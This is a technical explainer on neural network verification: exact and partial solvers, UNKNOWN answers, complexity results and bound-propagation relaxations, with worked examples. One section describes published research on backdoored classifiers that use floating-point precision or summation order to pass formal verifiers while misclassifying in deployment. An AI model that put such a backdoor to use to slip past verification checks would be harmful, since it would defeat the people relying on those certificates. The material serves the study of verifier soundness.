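# Partial solvers in neural network verification: fast checks that may answer "unknown"

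## Neural network verification as a satisfiability question

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network behaves as required on every input in a given region, or finding an input in that region on which it does not. Testing cannot prove this because it covers only finitely many inputs, while even a small region contains infinitely many. A network that passes every test may still fail on an untested input. The best-known failures of this kind are adversarial examples, which are inputs the network misclassifies even though they differ only slightly from one it classifies correctly.

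Answering a verification question exactly is computationally hard in a formal sense. Many tools therefore rely on partial solvers, which are fast checks that may answer "unknown". The easiest way to see what these checks give up is to compare them with the exact question and the exact methods for answering it.

### Network, region and property

A feedforward network passes its input through a series of layers. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, write the work of layer i as

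z_i = σ(W_i z_{i−1} + b_i),

where the matrix W_i holds the weights, the vector b_i holds the biases, z_0 is the input x, and the last vector is the output f(x). The entries of these vectors are the neurons. The activation function σ is in most of this literature the rectified linear unit, or ReLU: σ(v) = max(0, v), which leaves a positive number as it is and turns a negative number into zero. A ReLU neuron is active when its input is positive and inactive when its input is negative; at exactly zero the two descriptions agree. If one knew for every neuron which of the two it was, the whole network would collapse into a single linear formula. All the difficulty comes from not knowing.

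A verification problem consists of a network f, a set X of allowed inputs, and a set Y of acceptable outputs. The property to prove is that f(x) lies in Y whenever x lies in X. The standard example is robustness to small input changes. For an image x0 that the network labels correctly, X contains every image in which each pixel differs from the corresponding pixel of x0 by at most some small ε. The network outputs one score per label, and the highest score determines the label, so Y contains the outputs in which the correct label scores above every other. The property is then that no change of at most ε per pixel alters the label. Other measures of distance are possible, but with this one a few linear inequalities per pixel describe X exactly.

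The property fails exactly when some x in X has f(x) outside Y, and a solver can search for such an x. This makes verification a question of satisfiability, or whether a set of constraints has a solution. The constraints are that x lies in X, every intermediate value follows the network's equations, and f(x) lies outside Y. For a classifier with ten labels, the last constraint is an "or" over the nine wrong labels, at least one of which must score as high as the right one.

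When the query describes a violation of the property, SAT means that a violating input exists and the property is false, while UNSAT means that the property holds. This can confuse newcomers, because "satisfied" sounds like success. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. One property required that the advisory "clear of conflict" never receive the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Their solver returned SAT for 35 networks. The behaviour was acceptable, because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory, but the property as written was false. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes the same convention in the field's annual competition,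 where a specification defines what would count as a counterexample and a tool proves the property by showing that no counterexample exists.

### Soundness and completeness

Liu and colleagues allow a solver three outputs (holds, violated, unknown) and define three virtues it may have:

- Soundness: whenever the solver returns "holds", the property does hold.
- Completeness: the solver never returns "unknown", and whenever it returns "violated", the property really is violated.
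- Termination: the solver always finishes after finitely many steps.

A solver that meets all three conditions always returns a correct answer, never "unknown". Under the second half of the completeness condition, a false alarm makes a solver incomplete but not unsound. For example, a solver may report a violation because its overestimate of the network's possible outputs extends outside Y, even though every output the network can produce lies inside Y.

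Other authors define these terms differently. Katz and colleagues require both SAT and UNSAT answers to be correct for soundness, and for completeness they require that some sequence of steps lead from any starting point to one of the two answers. They treat whether a given run reaches an answer separately, under termination. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, repeat the survey's first two conditions and omit termination. The survey's own introduction uses a looser definition, which requires a complete algorithm only to recognise every property that holds, so the algorithm may answer "unknown" for a property that fails. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, define a complete verifier as one that answers any query "given sufficient time", and they point out that under a time limit it behaves like an incomplete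 one.

To interpret a claim of completeness, a reader needs to know whether it covers a single check or a whole procedure, and whether it assumes unlimited time. A solver proven complete can still run out of time without giving an answer.

The definitions assume exact arithmetic, but most solvers round. Katz and colleagues used floating-point numbers for speed and monitored the accumulated error, but they acknowledged that this does not guarantee soundness. The organisers of the 2026 competition recompute the output for every submitted counterexample in one fixed software environment. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that numerical details may still affect which side of a property's boundary an input falls on when it is extremely close to that boundary. Even so, the competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 points for an incorrect one.

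### How exact solvers work

If we fix whether each neuron is active or inactive, each ReLU becomes a linear equation with a linear condition attached. The result is a system of linear inequalities, which linear programming solves in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. An exact solver can therefore treat each neuron as a two-way choice and work through the combinations.

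Let l and u be lower and upper bounds on a neuron's input over the whole region. The neuron is always active if l is at least zero and always inactive if u is at most zero. Tjeng and colleagues call such neurons stable and all others unstable. Only unstable neurons need a choice between active and inactive, so a network with k of them has at most 2^k combinations.

A small network that Kwiatkowska and Zhang use for illustration makes the count concrete. It has two inputs and four ReLU neurons:

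z1 = max(0, x1 + x2), z2 = max(0, x1 − x2),

z3 = max(0, z1 + 3·z2), z4 = max(0, −z1 + 2·z2).

One of its outputs is y = −2·z3 − z4. Let both inputs range from −1 to 1. The inputs of z1 and z2 then range from −2 to 2, so both neurons are unstable. The input of z3 is never negative, because z1 and z2 are never negative, so z3 is stable. The input of z4 is −2 at the point (1, 1) and 4 at the point (1, −1), which makes z4 unstable. Hence k = 3, and there are eight cases. Suppose the property is that y stays above −18. The query asks whether some input in the square gives −18 or less, and each case is a small linear program:

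| z1 | z2 | z4 | y in this case | lowest y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| inactive | inactive | inactive | 0 | 0 |
| inactive | inactive | active | 0 | 0 |
| inactive | active | inactive | 0 | 0 |
| inactive | active | active | −8·x1 + 8·x2 | −16 |
| active | inactive | inactive | −2·x1 − 2·x2 | −4 |
| active | inactive | active | 0 | 0 |
| active | active | inactive | −8·x1 + 4·x2 | about −6.7 |
| active | active | active | −9·x1 + 7·x2 | −16 |

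No case goes below −16, so the answer is UNSAT and the property holds. If the property were instead that y stays above −15, the input (1, −1) would be a counterexample and the answer would be SAT. In the four of the eight cases where y is 0, the input of z4 can only be zero, so there is nothing to minimise. A good solver avoids spending time on such cases, but there may not be many of them. Ten unstable neurons give up to 1,024 combinations, and twenty can give over a million. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU neurons, and if all of them were unstable, the count could reach about 2 × 10^90.

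Reluplex, the solver of Katz and colleagues, is a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) method. SMT methods combine a search over yes-or-no choices with a specialised procedure for one kind of constraint, which in Reluplex is linear arithmetic with ReLUs. Reluplex extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear programs. It gives each ReLU neuron two variables, for its values before and after activation, and lets the pair temporarily violate the ReLU function. The solver repeatedly picks a variable that is outside its bounds, or a pair that violates the ReLU function, and repairs it. If no violations remain, the answer is SAT and the current values include an input that violates the property being checked. If a pair needs repeated repairs (five in the experiments), the solver splits on it, treating the neuron as active in one branch and inactive in the other. A branch closes when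 its constraints contradict one another, and if every branch closes, the answer is UNSAT.

Reluplex postpones splits because many never become necessary. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs often fixed the state of all the rest, and the nesting depth of splits stayed far below 300 on every property. Reluplex still timed out on one of the ten properties altogether, and on 4 of the 45 networks for another.

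Tjeng and colleagues instead hand the whole query to a solver for mixed-integer programs, which are linear programs in which some variables may take only whole values. For an unstable neuron with input x, output y and limits l and u, they introduce a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and require

y ≤ x − l(1 − a), y ≥ x, y ≤ u·a, y ≥ 0.

Setting a = 1 turns the first two conditions into y ≤ x and y ≥ x, so y = x and the neuron is active. Setting a = 0 turns the last two into y ≤ 0 and y ≥ 0, so y = 0. The second condition then forces x to be zero or negative, so the neuron is inactive. The four inequalities reproduce the ReLU exactly, with a encoding whether the neuron is active or inactive. Stable neurons need no such variable, which is why Tjeng and colleagues compute tight limits before the main search begins. The network is robust at x0 exactly when the resulting program has no solution.

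Both tools are slow by current standards, but their encodings are still used. The winner of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, uses a mixed-integer formulation for smaller networks. Otherwise it combines bound propagation with branch and bound. Bound propagation computes limits on the network's values layer by layer, and branch and bound splits a query into cases and drops those it has decided.

### How hard the query is

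Exact solvers can finish early, but no known method avoids exponential growth in running time in the worst case, and there is good reason to expect that none will. A yes-or-no problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate that one can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and every other problem in NP translates into it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for one NP-complete problem would therefore yield one for every problem in NP. This would mean that P = NP, which most theorists do not believe.

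Katz and colleagues stated that it is NP-complete to decide whether some input to a ReLU network satisfies given linear constraints on the input and the resulting output. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) found and repaired faults in both halves of the proof, though they saw no reason to doubt the result.

The first half of the proof must show that the problem is in NP. Katz and colleagues used the violating input itself as the certificate, but they did not show that whenever such an input exists, one can be written in reasonably few digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use the list of which neurons are active and which are inactive. Given this list, a single linear program completes the check. This also shows that a short violating input exists whenever any does.

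The second half of the proof must show that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem in NP. It does this by translating 3-SAT, a classic NP-complete problem, into a network. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false makes every clause true. Network inputs are real numbers, so the translation must force each of them towards 0 (false) or 1 (true). The construction of Katz and colleagues was meant to do this, but it also accepts an input of ½. Sälzer and Lange replace it with |x − ½| − ½, which two ReLUs can compute and which is zero only at 0 and 1.

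They then sharpened the result to networks with one hidden layer and one output. For a formula with n variables, the network takes n inputs between 0 and 1, adds up |x − ½| over all of them, and subtracts a penalty for each clause. The penalty is max(0, 1 − s), where s adds up x for each plain variable in the clause and 1 − x for each negated one. The sum of the |x − ½| terms reaches its maximum, n/2, only when every input is 0 or 1. At such inputs, a penalty is zero exactly when its clause is true. The output can therefore reach n/2 if and only if the formula has a satisfying assignment, so a fast way to verify that the output stays below n/2 would also solve 3-SAT quickly. The difficulty comes from the number of ReLU neurons rather than the depth. Sälzer and Lange show that if a fixed bound caps that number, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, as the 2^k count would suggest.

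Finding a violation is therefore NP-complete, while proving that there is none is complete for coNP, the class of problems whose complement lies in NP. The literature often blurs this distinction, and Katz and colleagues themselves describe verifying properties as NP-complete. Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, proves coNP-completeness both for verification of ReLU networks in general and for robustness of classification, though the hardness proof for robustness allows unlimited changes to the input. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, show that verification remains coNP-hard when the input region is bounded. Their result holds for networks with one hidden layer and one output, on every input region that contains an open set, such as a ball of any positive radius. *Iterated Narrow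 Networks* (2026) places the task of current complete verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, in the same class.

The distinction doesn't affect whether the problems can be solved in polynomial time, because a fast exact solver for either one would answer the other by swapping yes and no. It does affect what a solver can show afterwards. A solver can support a SAT answer with an input that anyone can run through the network, but an UNSAT answer has no comparably short certificate in general unless NP = coNP. The competition's rules reflect this difference. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce a valid counterexample for its answer to stand.

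## What a partial solver promises, and what "unknown" can mean

A partial solver escapes the exponential worst case by leaving some queries undecided. It receives the same query as an exact solver and returns SAT, UNSAT or UNKNOWN. Lu, Tan and Benedikt (2025), in *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing*, define such a solver, which they call a partial oracle, for networks that take graphs as input. In general terms, the definition has three conditions:

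- If the solver returns SAT, some allowed input violates the property.
- If the solver returns UNSAT, no allowed input violates the property.
- If the query leaves only one input to consider, the solver does not return UNKNOWN.

The last condition requires the solver to decide every fully specified input, meaning one with nothing left open. Lu and colleagues list this condition as a kind of soundness, but it restricts UNKNOWN answers and so resembles what most authors call completeness. An exact solver satisfies all of the conditions, however slow it is. Polynomial running time is a separate requirement, and it is the reason people accept UNKNOWN answers.

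The four-neuron network of Kwiatkowska and Zhang can illustrate such a solver. Its output y ranges from −16 to 0 when both inputs lie between −1 and 1. Suppose the solver first runs the network on the midpoint of the input region and returns SAT if the output violates the property. If it doesn't, the solver computes rough outer limits on y, layer by layer, and returns UNSAT if no value within them violates the property. Otherwise it returns UNKNOWN. On the full square, the midpoint gives y = 0 and the limits are −20 and 0.

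| A violation is | Correct answer | Partial solver's answer |
|---|---|---|
| y ≤ −25 | UNSAT | UNSAT |
| y ≤ −18 | UNSAT | UNKNOWN |
| y ≤ −15 | SAT | UNKNOWN |
| y ≤ 0 | SAT | SAT |

Both definite answers are correct, and each UNKNOWN is for a query that has a definite answer the solver failed to find. If we shrink the square to the single point (1, −1), both limits equal −16 and the solver decides every query of this form.

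The two correctness conditions matter most when the solver works inside a larger search that splits the region into pieces. A SAT answer for any piece settles the whole query, because a violating input in that piece is also in the region. An UNSAT answer covers only its own piece, but it lets the search drop that piece without checking its inputs, so nothing later in the search would correct a wrong UNSAT answer.

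A program that returned UNKNOWN to every query would never be wrong, but the condition on fully specified inputs excludes it. The condition also means that splitting can stop at any piece that contains a single input, because the solver must decide that piece, and can do so by running the network once. Pixel values vary continuously, however, so no finite number of cuts reduces a region of images to a single image. For ReLU networks, a natural substitute is a piece that fixes every neuron as active or inactive, because solving one linear program then decides the query.

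Many solvers satisfy these conditions, and Lu and colleagues describe the two extremes. A "sloppy" solver returns UNKNOWN for everything that is not fully specified. An exhaustive solver checks every allowed input and never returns UNKNOWN. Suppose the inputs differ in ten yes-or-no details, such as the presence of ten edges in a graph. The exhaustive solver evaluates up to 1,024 inputs in one call. With the sloppy solver, the surrounding search may have to make the same 1,024 evaluations, plus 1,023 calls that return UNKNOWN. Neither solver saves any work, whereas a useful one decides many partly specified queries with far less computation than enumeration.

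### Three causes of UNKNOWN

UNKNOWN means only that the solver established neither SAT nor UNSAT. The answer does not include the reason, which determines what would help resolve the query.

A solver often answers "unknown" because its approximation is too loose. In the example, the limit of −20 combines the largest values of z3 and z4, which are 8 and 4. But z3 reaches 8 only when z1 is 2, and z4 reaches 4 only when z1 is 0. No input achieves both, but the layer-by-layer limits don't account for this. A more precise method would find the true minimum of −16 and return UNSAT for the threshold of −18. With the threshold at −15, the solver failed because it tried too few inputs. It ran the network only at the midpoint. Running it at the corner (1, −1), where the output is −16, would have produced the SAT answer, which tighter limits could not do.

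A solver may also run out of time or memory even though its method would eventually have succeeded, so the answer depends on the machine and the limit as much as on the query. Solvers for satisfiability modulo theories, the family to which Reluplex belongs, can distinguish this cause from a weakness in the method. Under their common standard, SMT-LIB (2026), a solver answers "unknown" when its search ends without establishing "sat" or "unsat", and the user can then request a reason. The standard predefines two reasons, exhausted memory and a method known to be incomplete for this class of formulas. The solver cvc5 has a longer list in *UnknownExplanation*, which includes time limits, other resource limits, unsupported features, and runs that performed only preprocessing.

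SMT-LIB also describes an optional setting that places a reproducible limit on a solver's work. A solver that cannot decide the formula within this limit must return "unknown", and a higher limit may change that response to "sat" or "unsat". An exact solver with such a limit, or with an ordinary time limit, therefore meets the conditions for a partial solver, provided the limit lets it evaluate a fully specified input.

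A solver that answers "unknown" may still print the values it had reached. SMT-LIB requires those values to satisfy the constraints only if the answer was "sat". In verification, the values may be a spurious counterexample, one that the real network does not exhibit, so a user has to run them through the network before drawing conclusions.

The remaining cause is that a region can contain both inputs that violate the property and inputs that respect it. Whether this justifies UNKNOWN depends on the question. With the threshold of −15 again, the input (1, −1) violates the property and (0, 0) does not. A solver asked whether a violation exists should therefore return SAT, and if it returns UNKNOWN, it has missed the correct answer. But if the question is whether all inputs in the region violate the property or none do, neither is true, so UNKNOWN is the correct answer however good the solver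 is.

### When all cases must agree

Valentin, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *On Scaling Neurosymbolic Programming through Guided Logical Inference*, ask about agreement because they compute probabilities. Neural networks estimate several uncertain facts from raw data, and an ordinary program combines the facts into an output. The probability of an output is the total probability of all combinations of facts that lead to it, which may be too many to list. Their algorithm, DPNL, fixes the facts one at a time and consults an oracle about each partial assignment. The oracle returns 1 if every way of filling in the rest produces the target output, 0 if no way does, and "unknown" otherwise. DPNL counts all of the partial assignment's probability after a 1 and none of it after a 0. After "unknown", it picks an unfixed fact and examines each possible value separately.

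Valentin and colleagues call an oracle valid if its definite answers are correct and it decides every full assignment. Lu and colleagues set the same conditions, except that their positive answer refers to "some completion" instead of "every completion". A valid oracle is also complete if it returns 1 whenever all completions produce the target and 0 whenever none does. A complete oracle therefore answers "unknown" only when both outcomes remain possible.

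An example from the later version of the work, Valentin, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *DPNL*, makes the difference visible. A network reads a Sudoku grid of handwritten digits and gives, for each cell, a probability for each digit from 0 to 9. The program accepts the grid if no digit repeats in any row, column or block. A 9 × 9 grid has 10^81 possible readings. The oracle returns 0 as soon as it sees a repeated digit, which makes it valid but, for this size of grid, incomplete:

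| Partly filled 9 × 9 grid | Does a valid completion exist? | Complete oracle | Repeat-checking oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| two 5s in one row | no | 0 | 0 |
| no repeats, but an empty cell has 0 to 4 in its row and 5 to 9 in its column | no | 0 | unknown |
| all cells empty | yes | unknown | unknown |

In the middle row, every digit is already taken for the empty cell, so the grid has no valid completion. The repeat-checking oracle does not detect this and answers "unknown" because its approximation is loose. For the empty grid, "unknown" is correct and final, because some completions are valid Sudokus and others are not.

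A complete oracle's "unknown" thus establishes that at least one completion produces the target and at least one does not. Suppose the target output is "the property is violated". If a complete oracle returns 0, the verification query is UNSAT. If it returns 1 or "unknown", at least one input violates the property, so the query is SAT. One call would therefore decide the query exactly, so a complete oracle for neural networks must be as hard to compute as the exact answer, however often it returns "unknown".

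DPNL does not need a complete oracle. Valentin and colleagues prove that it terminates with the exact probability for any valid oracle. An incomplete oracle makes the algorithm explore more regions but does not affect the result. They also show that valid oracles can be safely combined. DPNL can query several in turn and take the first definite answer, so a fast oracle can handle the easy regions before a slower one is used on the rest. Partial solvers for verification can be combined in the same way and for the same reason.

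In this setting, the solver can also measure how much remains undecided. ApproxDPNL, a variant that may stop early, adds up the probability of the regions already certified to produce the target, which gives a lower bound on the target's probability. Adding the probability of all undecided regions gives an upper bound. On the task of adding two four-digit numbers from images of their digits, exact inference took 6.1 seconds per training sample and led to 83.2% test accuracy. With a time limit on each sample, the variant took 0.27 seconds and led to 82.7%. A limit can also be too short to be useful. On 4 × 4 Sudokus, networks trained with 0.05 seconds per sample did no better than chance, while those trained with 0.08 seconds reached 88%.

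### Three-valued model checking

The distinction between an avoidable and an unavoidable "unknown" predates neural network verification. Model checking represents a system as a graph of states and transitions and tests whether a property holds of it. In 1999, *Model Checking Partial State Spaces with 3-Valued Temporal Logics* by Bruns and Godefroid extended this method to models with missing facts, introducing a third truth value for those facts and for properties that depend on them.

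*Generalized Model Checking*, a sequel by Bruns and Godefroid, showed that this can take little computation. The method first rewrites the property so that negation applies only to basic facts, and treats each fact and its negation as separate items. An ordinary model checker then runs at most twice, once with every missing item set to false (the pessimistic run) and once with every missing item set to true (the optimistic run). The answer is "true" if the property holds in the pessimistic run, "false" if it fails in the optimistic run, and "unknown" otherwise. Godefroid (2013), in *May/Must Abstraction-Based Software Model Checking For Sound Verification and Falsification*, lists as an advantage that such models can both prove and disprove properties, whereas traditional conservative approximations, which take the same amount of computation, can only prove properties that must hold on every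 possible execution.

The fast method returns "unknown" too often. Suppose the fact p is missing and the property is "p or not p", which holds whether p is true or false. The pessimistic run sets both p and "not p" to false, the optimistic run sets both to true, and the result is "unknown". The method treats the two mentions of p as independent, much as the rough limits on y let z1 be 2 in one place and 0 in another. Bruns and Godefroid therefore defined a standard called "thorough" semantics, which a complete oracle meets. Under this standard, the answer is "unknown" only if one completion of the model makes the property true and another makes it false.

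Evaluating a property thoroughly takes considerable computation, because it means solving two problems of the form "does some completion satisfy this formula?". For propositional logic, that problem is NP-complete. For CTL and LTL, two standard languages for describing how a system behaves over time, it is EXPTIME-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists. An ordinary CTL check takes time proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the size of the formula, while Bruns and Godefroid's thorough algorithm takes time quadratic in the size of the model and exponential in the size of the formula.

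### Wrong answers

An UNKNOWN answer slows verification but doesn't introduce a false premise into the search. The search can split the query, call a slower solver or leave the case to a person. If the solver returns a wrong SAT with a counterexample, running the network once on that counterexample exposes the error. A wrong UNSAT is worse, because it certifies a region that contains violations and usually comes with nothing as easy to check.

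Rounding is one source of such errors. It affects both the network and the solver, because computers usually run both in floating-point arithmetic, which stores each number with a limited number of digits. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the example of SoftSign, an activation function that mathematically never decreases as its input grows, but sometimes does in standard 32-bit arithmetic. A solver that analyzes the exact function would certify a property that the running program lacks.

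Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used this gap to build an attack. Their main device is a neuron that adds its weights in a fixed order: 2^24, then 1, then −2^24. The exact sum is 1, and 64-bit arithmetic gives the same result. In 32-bit arithmetic, the next number after 2^24 is 2^24 + 2, so the added 1 is rounded away and the sum is 0. The neuron's output therefore shows which precision the computer is using. A similar neuron built around 2^53 loses the 1 even in 64-bit arithmetic. Szász and colleagues connected such neurons to a backdoor in a network that classifies handwritten digits. The network then works normally at one precision, with 98.11% test accuracy, and misclassifies almost everything at the other, with 0.11%.

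Three other networks behave differently depending on the order of addition, which also affects rounding and varies with hardware and software. In PyTorch on a graphics processor, one of them scored 0.11% when given images one at a time and 98.11% when given them in batches of ten.

Szász and colleagues then ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on the first 100 images of the standard MNIST test set. A configuration passed only if it certified none of the images as robust.

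| Backdoor trigger | Configurations that failed, out of ten |
|---|---|
| arithmetic precision | 10 |
| order of addition, easy to detect | 0 |
| order of addition, harder | 6 |
| order of addition, hardest | 10 |

The tools that failed include Tjeng and colleagues' mixed-integer tool MIPVerify and the branch-and-bound tool β-CROWN, even though both count as complete procedures.

These networks were designed to fool verifiers, so the experiment does not measure how often ordinary networks receive false certificates. The hardest backdoor did not activate in any of the eight computing environments that Szász and colleagues tried, though they argue that a sound verifier must still account for it. The failures also stem more from differences between the network in exact arithmetic and the network as it runs on a computer than from mistakes in the verifiers' reasoning. For the nine configurations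 that ran in 64-bit arithmetic, the network with the precision backdoor does behave normally as a function on real numbers.

An older attack, which Zombori and colleagues published in 2021, targets numerical errors inside the verifier. When Szász and colleagues reran it, it succeeded against three of the eight configurations that produced a result, including MIPVerify. Only verifiers that use numerical optimisation are vulnerable to it.

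A solver can guard against rounding errors by accepting more UNKNOWN answers. Interval arithmetic, the simplest form of bound propagation, rounds each lower limit down and each upper limit up. This keeps the true value between the limits but loosens them slightly, so the solver may answer UNKNOWN where it would otherwise have answered UNSAT. Szász and colleagues suspect that wider intervals helped four configurations detect the harder order-based backdoor, though they regard those successes as luck. They prove that the limits also contain the values the running network computes if the solver uses the same precision, rounding rules and fixed order of operations. If the order can change between runs, limits computed for one order may not contain the result of another, and Szász and colleagues know of no verifier that is sound in that case.

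## How a polynomial-time check reaches its answer

A typical partial solver runs two procedures on the same query. The first searches for an input that violates the property and can establish only SAT. The second checks a relaxation of the network, a simpler set of constraints that allows everything the network can do and possibly more. If the relaxation allows no violation, the network has none either, so the answer is UNSAT. A violation in the relaxation may not exist in the network, so this procedure cannot establish SAT. If the search finds no violation but the relaxation allows one, the solver returns UNKNOWN.

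A network with one input and two ReLU neurons is enough to produce all three answers. Its output is

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x),

and x ranges from −1 to 1. The first neuron outputs x when x is positive, and the second outputs −x when x is negative. The output is therefore the absolute value of x, and its maximum is 1. The property "y is at most 1.5" holds, so the correct answer to that query is UNSAT. The property "y is at most 0.9" fails, so the correct answer is SAT.

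### Searching for a counterexample

The simplest search runs the network on a few selected inputs. For the property that y is at most 0.9, the input x = 1 gives y = 1, which violates the property, so the answer is SAT. The midpoint x = 0 gives y = 0, so a solver that tries only the midpoint finds no counterexample.

A check can use gradients to choose better inputs to test. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack on image classifiers, starts at an input in the region and computes which small change would move the output fastest towards a violation. It takes a step in that direction, moves back to the nearest point in the region if the step went outside, and repeats. Each step takes about as much computation as one forward and one backward pass through the network, so a search with a fixed number of steps runs in polynomial time.

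In the example, a search that starts at x = 0.1 reaches x = 1, but one that starts at exactly 0 doesn't move if the software follows the usual convention of setting the slope of ReLU at zero to zero. Starting from several random points avoids this problem.

### Interval bounds

The cheapest relaxation is interval arithmetic, which keeps only a lower and an upper limit for each neuron. Suppose a neuron has weights w_j and bias b, and its inputs lie between l_j and u_j. Before the activation function, its limits are

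lower = b + Σ(w_j > 0) w_j·l_j + Σ(w_j < 0) w_j·u_j,

upper = b + Σ(w_j > 0) w_j·u_j + Σ(w_j < 0) w_j·l_j.

The two sums separate the positive weights from the negative ones because a positive weight contributes most when its input is largest, and a negative weight when its input is smallest. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so it turns the limits l and u into max(0, l) and max(0, u).

In the example, the inputs of the two neurons are x and −x, and both range from −1 to 1. Both outputs therefore range from 0 to 1, so the relaxation allows y to range from 0 to 2. Since 2 is more than the threshold of 1.5, the relaxation admits a violation. The search finds no violation because none exists, and the solver returns UNKNOWN. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) explains that a bound on the wrong side of the threshold is inconclusive because the true extreme may lie on either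 side of the threshold.

As with the limit of −20 on the four-neuron network, the intervals combine values that no single input produces. Here, y could reach 2 only if x were 1 for the first neuron and −1 for the second. But the intervals are quick to compute. With m layers of n neurons each, they take on the order of m·n² multiplications, about as many as running the network twice.

### The triangle relaxation

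A tighter relaxation keeps the link between a neuron's input and its output. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, replaced each ReLU by three linear inequalities. If z is the input of an unstable neuron, a is its output, and l and u are the limits on z, then

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The last inequality describes the straight line through (l, 0) and (u, u), the two ends of the ReLU graph. The graph bends upwards at z = 0, so it never rises above this line. The three inequalities enclose a triangle. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, note that this triangle is the tightest convex relaxation of a single ReLU as a function of z alone.

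The mixed-integer encoding of Tjeng and colleagues gives every unstable neuron a variable that must be 0 or 1. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2025) explains that if the variable may take any value from 0 to 1, the encoding allows exactly the points of the triangle. This change removes the exponential search, but also the guarantee of a definite answer.

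For the two neurons of the example, l = −1 and u = 1. The upper lines are

ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2.

Adding the inequalities cancels x and gives y ≤ 1. This proves that y cannot exceed 1.5, so the solver answers UNSAT in a single call, without checking the active and inactive cases of each neuron separately. The true maximum of y is also 1.

The upper limit of 1 on y is not enough to decide whether y is always at most 0.9. The relaxation allows y = 1 at every x, including x = 0, where the network outputs 0, so the point x = 0, y = 1 is a spurious counterexample. Running the network at x = 1 gives a real counterexample, so the answer is SAT.

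The area of the triangle is |l|·u/2, which roughly measures how much the relaxation adds at one neuron. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) defines the relaxation error as this area between the linear limits and the exact function. If both l and u shrink by half, the area falls to a quarter. Tight limits in the early layers therefore matter a great deal, because the triangles in later layers depend on them.

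### Propagating lines through the layers

In a deeper network, the limits on the output must be traced back through several layers of neurons. CROWN, a method that Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, does this without an optimisation solver. It bounds each unstable neuron by one line from above, the upper side of the triangle, and one line from below, a ≥ α·z, with a slope α between 0 and 1. To find a lower limit on the output, it proceeds as follows:

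1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the last layer's neurons.
2. Replace each neuron with a positive weight by its lower line, and each neuron with a negative weight by its upper line.
3. Substitute the formula for the neurons' inputs, which gives a weighted sum of the neurons one layer earlier.
4. Repeat until only the network's inputs remain.

The result is a linear function c·x + d that never exceeds the output in the region. If every pixel may differ from x0 by at most ε, the function's minimum is c·x0 + d − ε·Σ|c_j|, which can be computed without a search. Swapping the upper and lower lines gives an upper limit in the same way. The method also works for other activation functions, such as the sigmoid, if suitable lines are available.

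The four-neuron network of Kwiatkowska and Zhang shows the gain over intervals. Its output is y = −2·z3 − z4, and z3 always equals z1 + 3·z2. The input of z4 is −z1 + 2·z2, with interval limits of −2 and 4, so its upper line is z4 ≤ (2/3)(−z1 + 2·z2) + 4/3. Substituting both gives

y ≥ −(4/3)·z1 − (22/3)·z2 − 4/3.

Both weights are negative, so the next step uses the upper lines z1 ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 and z2 ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 1. The result is

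y ≥ −(13/3)·x1 + 3·x2 − 10.

Over the square, this function is lowest at (1, −1), where it equals about −17.3. Intervals gave −20, and the true minimum is −16.

Two earlier UNKNOWN answers now become definite. If a violation means y ≤ −18, the new limit rules it out, so the answer is UNSAT. If a violation means y ≤ −15, the limit does not rule it out, but running the network at the corner where the linear function is lowest gives −16, so the answer is SAT. If a violation means y ≤ −17, the answer remains UNKNOWN, because −16 is above −17 and the corner is therefore a spurious counterexample.

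#### Choosing the lower line

The bounds l and u determine the upper line, but the solver can choose the slope α of the lower line. Zhang and colleagues set α to 1 if u is at least |l| and to 0 otherwise. The area between the lower line and the ReLU graph is then the smaller of l²/2 and u²/2. DeepPoly, another widely used propagation method, uses the same area criterion, according to Huchette and colleagues.

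This choice produced larger certified regions than Fast-Lin, an earlier method that gives both lines the same slope. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 image classifier with 1,024 neurons per layer, the average certified change per pixel rose 26%, from 0.00134 to 0.00169. The average computation time rose from 9 to 17 seconds.

Minimizing the area at each neuron does not guarantee the best limit on the output. Suppose x in the absolute-value network ranges from −1 to 2. The first neuron's input has the same range, so α is 1, while the second's ranges from −2 to 1, so α is 0. The lower lines add up to y ≥ x, which allows values down to −1, but interval arithmetic gives the correct lower limit of 0. Since both limits are valid, a solver can compute both and keep the better one.

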